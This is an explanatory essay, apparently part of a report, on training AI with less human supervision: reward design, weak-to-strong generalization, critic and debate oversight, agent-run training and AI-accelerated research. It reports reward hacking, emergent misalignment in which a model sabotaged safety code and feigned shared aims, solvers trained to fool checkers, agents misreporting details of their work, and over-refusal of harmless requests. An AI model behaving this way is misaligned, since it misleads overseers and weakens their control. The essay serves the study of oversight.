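Sutton restated the case for learning from experience at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. *Father of Reinforcement Learning: Static Data Has Hit Its Ceiling* (Jin, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that today's models repackage human knowledge and can't discover any themselves. He said they lack goals and rewards, so they can't tell whether their actions were good. He added that developers have used up many of the high-quality sources of data, and pointed to AlphaGo and AlphaProof as proof that learning from experience works.

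OpenAI's geometry result, published two months earlier, is hard to reconcile with the claim that current models discover nothing. The result is more consistent with Sutton's recommendation, because reasoning models now learn from rewards as well as from human text.

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that language models owe their success to the scale of human data as well as to computation. Many people see these models as the perfect example of what Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", that methods built on researchers' knowledge eventually lose to methods that exploit computing power. Although researchers stopped writing their knowledge into the program, the training text brought in far more human knowledge.

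Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go is misleading. A game program can generate as much data as it needs, all of the same quality, and choose which positions to study. Text has to be written, and even text written by AI depends on people, because the model that wrote it learned from them. In an interview Rogers quotes, Sutton similarly describes language models as "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". But Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that learn from people, while Rogers thinks dependence on people is unavoidable wherever human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn. Rogers also warns that learning from real-world experience has drawbacks. If a company trains its customer-service chatbot on live customers, the chatbot's mistakes can harm them.

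The record mostly supports Rogers about where today's abilities came from. Of the systems described here, only AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and R1-Zero began with a model trained on human text. OpenAI's geometry proof relied on ideas already well known in algebraic number theory, although applying them to points on a plane surprised the experts. None of this shows that the next advance needs more human data, since a mathematician also learns from textbooks before proving something new.

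### A ladder of receding supervision

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* sorts training methods into five levels by what people must keep supplying while the model learns.

| Level | What people keep supplying | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A judgement, answer or test for every task | A mathematics problem with a known answer, or a rater's choice between two replies |
| L1 | Standards, which a reusable grader then applies | A reward model, or an AI judge with a medical rubric |
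| L2 | Tasks and environments | SPIRAL, which learns from wins and losses in language games |
| L3 | Broad goals, limits and starting material | Agent World Model, which generates databases, tools, tasks and tests of success |
| L4 | Aims, safety limits and independent audits | No complete example; CURE comes partway, by improving a program-writer and a test-writer together |

RLHF covers L0 and L1, because people label some answers and the reward model scores the rest. Much of RLVR is also at L0. A program can mark a million answers to one problem, but each new problem needs its own answer key or tests. An automatic reward can therefore take as much human work per task as a preference label, or more if an expert has to write the tests.

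At L2, some methods replace the answer key with a majority vote among the model's own answers. The model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward. If six of ten attempts give 12 and four give 15, training reinforces 12, even if the right answer is 15. This can help when the majority is usually right, but after long training the model may settle on stock answers that agree with one another and are wrong.

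At L3, the model or a partner also invents the tasks. To keep them at a useful difficulty, some methods reward the inventor by

reward for a task = p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts that solve it. The reward is 0.25 for a task that the solver gets right half the time, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero for a task that is trivial or impossible. Those are also the tasks from which GRPO learns nothing.

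L4 is an ideal in which rewards, tasks and the model all improve together. Even at L4, people set the aims and limits and carry out independent audits. The ladder describes who does the recurring work. It doesn't rank systems by capability or safety, or account for how much human knowledge went into the tools and data at the start.

The survey describes one failure that shows why outside checks matter. In a system called SPELL, the grading model learned only from its own majority votes, and its errors built up until it marked every answer correct. The remedy was to keep testing the grader on questions whose answers a fixed rule could verify.

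### Missing checks and faulty ones

Much useful work cannot be checked exactly. A story, an open-ended question or a long task for an AI agent may have several good outcomes, and which is best can depend on the user or on what happens months later. According to the survey, reasoning learned through RLVR helps much less with general questions than with checkable problems. Some studies also find that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. In other studies, longer training extended that range on certain hard tasks.

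Mathematics has the best checks, and even there someone has to make sure the computer is checking the right statement. The Lean version of the matrix result, for example, leaves out division, while the written paper allows it. Maier explains that this makes little difference to the exponent, because of a theorem Volker Strassen proved in 1973, but it takes someone who knows the field to say so. The checks are still worth having. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which it had formalised, after someone found a sign error.

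Outside formal proof, models find many ways to pass a check without doing the task. If a checker for logic puzzles tests only whether a rule gives the right output on the listed cases, a model can list the cases instead of finding the rule. Some AI graders have given credit for answers that were only punctuation, or for a stock opening such as a promise to reason step by step. In experiments cited in the survey, even random rewards improved a model's scores, apparently by bringing out habits it already had. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the reward measured the right thing.

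Wrongly accepting a bad answer generally does more damage than wrongly rejecting a good one. The GRPO formula suggests why. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth passes by exploiting a gap in the tests. The eighth attempt's training signal is +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each correct answer when two of eight passed. Training therefore pushes the model harder towards a trick when the trick is rarer. Rejecting a good answer usually just slows learning.

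For capability, the argument for less human judgement is strong wherever success can be tested exactly, because people's ability to judge each answer no longer sets the limit there. It is much weaker for the rest of what people want from AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky worries that this includes making AI better at making AI.

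### Fewer chances to intervene

Silver and Sutton admit that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer opportunities to step in, so they need stronger grounds for trusting it. Such systems could also be harder to interpret if they no longer learn from people or think as people do.

They also see some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad goal gradually, so that an agent told to make paperclips would get a revised reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. And experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI self-improvement.

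The first two benefits depend on people noticing the problem and on the agent responding to their concern rather than hiding its cause. Grounded rewards can also mislead. Silver and Sutton's list of possible ones includes "likes", and their paper came out in the same month that thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Slow tests do limit the pace of self-improvement when it depends on drug trials, but hardly in mathematics or software, where a computer can run the test in seconds.

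Learning to cheat on automatic checks can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that were open to such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with malicious requests and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

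The researchers had supplied the information about cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that a faulty check can lead to wider misbehaviour as well as bad programs. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, presumably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being a harmful system.

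MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary RLHF. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests, which resembled its human-preference training, but kept misbehaving in agent tasks. Taking people out of the reward therefore leaves them with more safety work elsewhere, because they have to find the gaps in the checks, decide what the checks should forbid, and examine behaviour that no reward measured.

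## Human feedback on work that people cannot fully judge

Much of what people want from AI can't be checked exactly, and some of it will be too difficult for human raters to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human raters couldn't reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant describes it honestly.

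The developer could collect their labels anyway and hope that the model learns what the raters meant, even where they were wrong. This might work, because a model that can write the code can probably also tell a good deal about whether the code follows the instructions. The labels would then only have to draw out that ability. But training rewards the model for matching the labels, and it could match them just as well by learning to predict what a rater would say, including the rater's mistakes.

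### A small model teaching a large one

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested which of these happens by using a small language model in place of the human raters and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples, and it made many mistakes. They fine-tuned the large model on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

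Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the large model, the student, does better than the small model that taught it. Burns and colleagues measured it as

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the score of the copy that learned from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

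The team used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pre-trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as commonsense reasoning | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
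| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, but over 40% for some pairs of similar size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra fine-tuning without labels, though most of the gap remained |

The confidence reward encourages the student to keep its own prediction when the teacher's label contradicts it. On the language tasks, it raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It made smaller students slightly worse, presumably because their confidence was less justified.

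With unlimited labels and plain fine-tuning, a student should learn to copy its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this on the preference task. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose, then began falling well before it had gone through the data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered roughly another 5% of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct labels. More labels from a weak supervisor can therefore make a strong model worse, so hiring more raters may not make up for their limits.

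Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging for scaling with model size, but it helped little on the preference task. That task matters most here because the reward model in RLHF predicts preferences.

### Whether the result applies to people

Jan Leike, who had worked on the experiment at OpenAI, described the poor result on preferences as "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale" in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The reasoning is that models will at some point be smarter than the people who label their answers, which will make those people weak supervisors. If their labels work no better than the small model's did, developers will have strong models that use only part of their ability.

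Leike also cautioned that people are different from small models, so this is an argument by analogy and not a proof. In 2024, people could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

Burns and colleagues give three reasons the analogy could be too optimistic. A large model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so human mistakes may be much easier for it to imitate than a small model's mistakes. Its pre-training text also included examples of people performing these language tasks, which may have made the ability easy to draw out. Knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to draw out because no text demonstrates it.

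The experiment could also be too pessimistic. The small model labelled each example once, while people can take longer, look things up, admit that they don't know, or change the instructions when they see what has gone wrong. In the preference task, the "correct" labels were people's own choices. The experiment tested whether a large model could recover those human preferences from a small model's poor imitation of them, and the large model fell short of human judgement.

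For these reasons, the experiment can't establish the level of ability at which human labels stop working. It does show that a strong model won't reliably work out what its supervisor meant, and that success on one kind of task is weak evidence of success on another. Someone who had seen only the language results would have expected RLHF to scale much better than the preference results suggest.

Leike argued that drawing out a model's full abilities would help against deception, although a model that underperforms is not obviously dangerous. Developers use models as reward models and as monitors of other models. If spotting bad behaviour is easier than hiding it, a monitor working at full ability should catch an agent of similar strength. And if a model puts all its ability into a task, it has none left for plotting against its developers. Leike conceded that a model could behave well almost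 always and wait for a rare opportunity, but argued that it would still need some effort on every task to check whether the opportunity had come. That effort could be very small, so the argument about monitors seems stronger.

### Later work on weak supervision

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors that depend mainly on the teacher and on the training objective. A good teacher has to generalise well to new examples and be well calibrated, meaning confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. The student also must not be trained too long on the teacher's labels, which fits what Burns and colleagues observed. In one setting, and under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree.

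The demand for calibration is hard for RLHF to meet. A choice between two answers doesn't record how sure the rater was, and raters persuaded by a wrong answer are confident when they should be unsure.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how Anthropic had AI agents work on the problem in 2026. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. Two human researchers first spent a week improving four of the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models on a dataset of chats. According to Anthropic, the agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000. The Decoder reports that nine agents, all instances of Claude Opus 4.6, shared a forum and could send their work to an evaluation server. It also reports that the improvement disappeared in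 production.

The agents could tell good ideas from bad ones only because somebody already knew the correct labels, which are needed to calculate the share of the gap recovered. A developer supervising a superhuman model would lack those labels. A method found this way may suit only one dataset and one pair of models, which could explain why it didn't carry over. The 97% result shows that a weak teacher's labels can be enough in a particular case, but it doesn't give developers a method they can rely on when they have no answers to test it against.

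### Critics that point out mistakes

Developers can help raters make fewer mistakes, rather than relying on the model to perform well despite them. Researchers call this scalable oversight. It assumes that work is easier to judge than to do, and that a good assistant makes judging easier still. For example, a reader may search a long program for an hour without finding its bug, but confirm the bug in a minute once someone points to the line.

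OpenAI tried perhaps the simplest version, which Leike described in the same talk. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a bug and described it. The team then used RLHF to train a critic model to write helpful comments pointing out such flaws. Planting bugs helps because the altered code is almost certainly worse than the original, even if the developer doesn't know how good the original was.

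People preferred the critic's comments to ChatGPT's, and the critic missed far fewer bugs. Leike guessed that the improvement was equivalent to about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training. But the test used the same kind of planted bugs that the critic had trained on, and natural mistakes can be subtler.

The team then tested whether the critic made people better judges. They gave people a mixture of working and faulty programs and asked which were which, without letting them run the code or write tests. People with the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike summed up the result as "a resounding 'maybe'". A stronger critic might produce a clearer benefit. On this evidence, though, a critic can find more bugs and write comments that people like without much improving their final judgement.

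Leike described another experiment that changed the answers instead of the judge. It used school-level mathematics problems and three models:

- an honest solver, rewarded for solving the problem correctly and convincing a checker
- a sneaky solver, rewarded for getting it wrong and convincing the checker anyway
- a small checker, rewarded for telling the two apart

The honest solver had to write solutions that a weak checker could follow, and the checker had to learn the sneaky solver's tricks. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became quicker and more accurate at judging the honest solver's work. When the team trained a solver only to be correct, people became less accurate. The game reduced the unreadable or misleading work that had fooled evaluators after RLHF. It also held the honest solver well below the accuracy it could probably have reached, so making its work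 easy to check reduced its capability somewhat here. Leike thought that letting the model think privately before writing a readable solution might help, but the team hadn't tried it. The training also required known answers, because each solver's reward depended on whether its solution was right.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge who may be weaker than either, on the theory that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate produces more accurate training labels.

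In this version of debate, one copy of a strong model writes a solution, and a second copy reads it and decides whether to agree. Each copy then writes two speeches, without seeing the speech the other is writing in the same round. A weaker model reads everything and judges whether the solution is correct. Neither copy has to defend a position it thinks is false. The baseline for comparison is consultancy, in which the strong model argues for its own solution and no other model responds.

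Elasky and colleagues used 976 competition programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. They wanted a measure that would not flatter a judge who approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge is 70% accurate without checking anything. They therefore calculated the following score separately for right and wrong solutions, and averaged the two:

score = 2 × correct verdicts / (2 × correct verdicts + false alarms + misses)

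The judge who approves everything scores 140/170, or 0.82, for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its average is only 0.41. The table shows how much adding a critic changes this average, in points out of 100.

| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
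| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, and the other two changes are not. The gain for the first pair halved to 7.3 points when the team used a simpler prompt, so the exact sizes are not very reliable.

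The Gemini result is the most encouraging one for scaling beyond human skill. The judge could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, but a critic helped it recognise wrong solutions to many of the others. The critic can point to an example that the proposed rule gets wrong, and the judge can check that example even if it could not have found the right rule itself.

In all three successful pairs, debate mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 points, and hardly more likely to reject right ones. This is useful for training, because wrongly approved answers usually do the most damage there.

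Debate seems to help only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. Both conditions were missing in the pairs that didn't improve. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the team reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and it tended to quote the critic instead.

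The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and 94–99% of the time judges reached the same verdict with or without the later speeches. A developer could therefore generate an answer, ask for one independent critique and show both to the judge, which is close to the method OpenAI tried with people.

Judges who benefited from debate scored within 3 points of the critic, which suggests that debate gives the judge the critic's skill and little more. The critic was a copy of the model that had written the solution, and it mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. The judge will also miss mistakes that both copies overlook.

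These judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show that debate would help people. Earlier results with people were mixed. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped most when the judge couldn't see the text and needed the debaters to quote from it. They also cite a study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's success rate always fell as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

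Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels, and they chose tasks with known answers so they could grade the judges. They suggest that before using debate, a developer should check whether the critic beats the judge on the intended task. That check also depends on knowing the correct verdicts, which nobody has for a research plan or a company's long-term strategy. Ye and Benton's experiment with expert reviews had the same gap, since a stronger AI model stood in for the expert.

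### Votes for agents that train models

People can also give feedback on a finished model without following how it was trained. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose the data and write the training code, while people judged only the results. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. The experiment did not go that far, because the agents trained a separate, smaller model and didn't change themselves.

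Ten leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, worked as agents to turn the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model into an assistant. Each had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own running costs. All ten produced working assistants. Visitors to a website and a conference then asked questions, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side and voted for the better one.

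In the second stage, each agent received the questions, both answers and the vote from 213 to 276 such comparisons involving its own model. It then had three more days to improve the model, and had to work out for itself what people liked. Different visitors compared the new models in a second round of voting. Both rounds included NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, as a fixed reference.

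Eight of the ten agents improved their model's rating relative to the reference, after a correction for length and formatting. The median gain over all ten was 28 points. The ratings convert to win rates by

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

so a model that had been level with the reference would win about 54% of votes after gaining 28 points. The largest gain was much bigger. The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained went from 207 points behind to 35 behind, which takes its expected share of votes against the reference from 23% to 45%.

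A few hundred comparisons is very little feedback by the standards of RLHF, and would have been too few to train a useful reward model in OpenAI's 2022 study of overoptimisation. The agents could use so few because they could also read them to find out what was wrong with their models. They noticed that the models gave incomplete answers, refused harmless requests, repeated themselves or stopped too early, and they changed the data and prompts to address these faults.

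But every agent received both the feedback and three extra days of training, so the design can't show how much of the improvement came from the votes. Huang and colleagues say that their comparisons "do not isolate the effect of human feedback". A control group with the same three days and no votes would have settled much of the question, and a group with randomly shuffled votes would have shown whether the agents were learning from people's choices or just from seeing their questions.

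There are some hints that time alone wasn't enough. In the first stage, GPT-6 Astra settled on its final model after 43 hours and Muse Spark 1.3 after 56. Both kept training for the remaining days, but neither found a better one. Agents that used more processor time didn't get higher ratings either. But these comparisons are within and between single runs, and they can't replace a control group.

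The ten gains are also not fully independent, because each is measured against the same reference model. If that model's rating was slightly too high in the first round or too low in the second, all ten agents would appear to improve. The median gain is 28 points, so such an error could matter.

### What the votes left out

In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and some agents noticed. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write more. Another selected prompts and checkpoints (saved versions of its model) using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

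The typical answer from the DeepSeek-trained model grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of the added length may have been useful, since 61 tokens is too short for many questions and people had ranked the model last. The correction for style can't distinguish more complete answers from ones that are merely longer. Among the other agents, Step 5 Preview trained a model that gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, and GPT-6 Astra's model kept its place with answers about 40% shorter.

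Benchmark scores barely changed in the second stage. On 12 tests of ability, Huang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base model's score and that of NVIDIA's assistant each model had closed. The median change in the second stage was 2 percentage points of that gap. The models that gained most with voters weren't the ones that gained most on the tests.

Safety improved for some models but not all. MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model gained 68 points with voters but became less safe. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Three other models became safer on the same test, including DeepSeek's, whose score fell from 12.2 to 1.2. The instructions to the agents didn't mention safety. Visitors mostly asked for analysis, explanations, facts, advice and mathematics, so their votes probably contained little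 information about dangerous requests.

People could judge these conversations reasonably well, so the experiment doesn't test feedback on work beyond human skill. It shows a different limit, because voters saw only the answers to their own questions and could completely miss a change in how the model responded to dangerous requests. Finding that change took a separate safety test that researchers had chosen in advance.

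Researchers also had to watch the agents, and found that some gave wrong details in the documents describing their models, such as the hardware they had used. They saw no attempts to persuade voters or manipulate the voting. When the agents' memory reservations left processors idle, the organisers imposed a limit. People had given up control over training decisions, but they still ran the platform and could end a session.

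### The case for co-improvement

Weston and Foerster would rather keep people involved in the research itself. They define co-improvement as people and AI doing research together and making each other better at it. They contrast this with autonomous self-improvement, in which people build the first system and then take no further part. They object in particular to AI systems learning from their own experience with little human cooperation. Their proposal covers the whole research process, including choosing problems, designing benchmarks, planning and running experiments, analysing errors and writing down the values a system should follow.

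Their argument for speed is based on how AI has advanced. Big steps usually combined new data with a new method. For example, the neural network AlexNet was trained on the labelled images of ImageNet, and RLVR was applied to collections of checkable problems. Human researchers found each combination after many dead ends. AI is not yet good enough to find the next one alone, and people and AI have different strengths, so a team of both should find it sooner.

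They argue that collaboration is safer because people who take part at every step can steer the work, whereas an autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a goal that leaves out what people need. A collaborative AI could also help find flaws in its own design, or help develop theory strong enough to prove that a system is safe. They want developers to train and test AI specifically for collaboration, just as years of targeted effort made it good at coding.

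Weston and Foerster offer no experiments. They cite RLHF as an example of a discovery that human researchers made, but its success is weak evidence for their proposal because people could be useful as raters without being useful as researchers, or the reverse. An RLHF rater compares finished answers to a question somebody else chose, usually in minutes or less. A researcher decides which question to ask, notices when a measurement is misleading and abandons a plan that isn't working. Li and colleagues came closer to a test when they gave expert direction to only one of a project's two branches. The direction helped, but this was a single small project.

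### How fast, and how safe

The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to AI. A summary by Globaia adds that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and that the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

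This supports Weston and Foerster for now, but with large uncertainty, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also compares people who have AI help with people who have less of it, whereas the dispute is about how people with AI compare with AI alone.

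On narrow problems, AI alone can already be faster. Anthropic's agents recovered 97% of the gap in the weak-to-strong problem, after two researchers had recovered 23%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But the weak-to-strong result disappeared in production. Noticing that a good score doesn't mean a good method is the sort of job Weston and Foerster want people to keep.

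A simple calculation shows why the claim about speed may hold now and fail later. Suppose people have to do a share h of the research at their usual pace, and AI does the rest s times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If people keep 20% of the work and AI is ten times as fast at the rest, research goes 3.6 times as fast. It can never go more than 5 times as fast, however fast AI becomes. Once AI can do that 20% well enough, removing people will be faster. Weston and Foerster accept that AI will overtake people in more and more areas, so in the long run their case has to rest on safety.

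People already lead a shrinking share of AI research and development at Anthropic. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the February figure at under 1% and bases the estimate on ratings by the company's own models. People supervised the work that Claude led, but the estimate doesn't show whether Claude's leadership made the research better or how well the supervisors understood what they approved. Anthropic also proposes measuring how well people can oversee its agents.

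The safety benefit depends on that understanding. A researcher who checks an agent's reasoning can catch a bad experiment or a goal that has drifted, but one who only has time to accept the agent's summary is like the gpt-oss judge, which stopped checking once it had a critique. To steer the work, people need to be present, but they also need time, independent tests and the authority to stop it.
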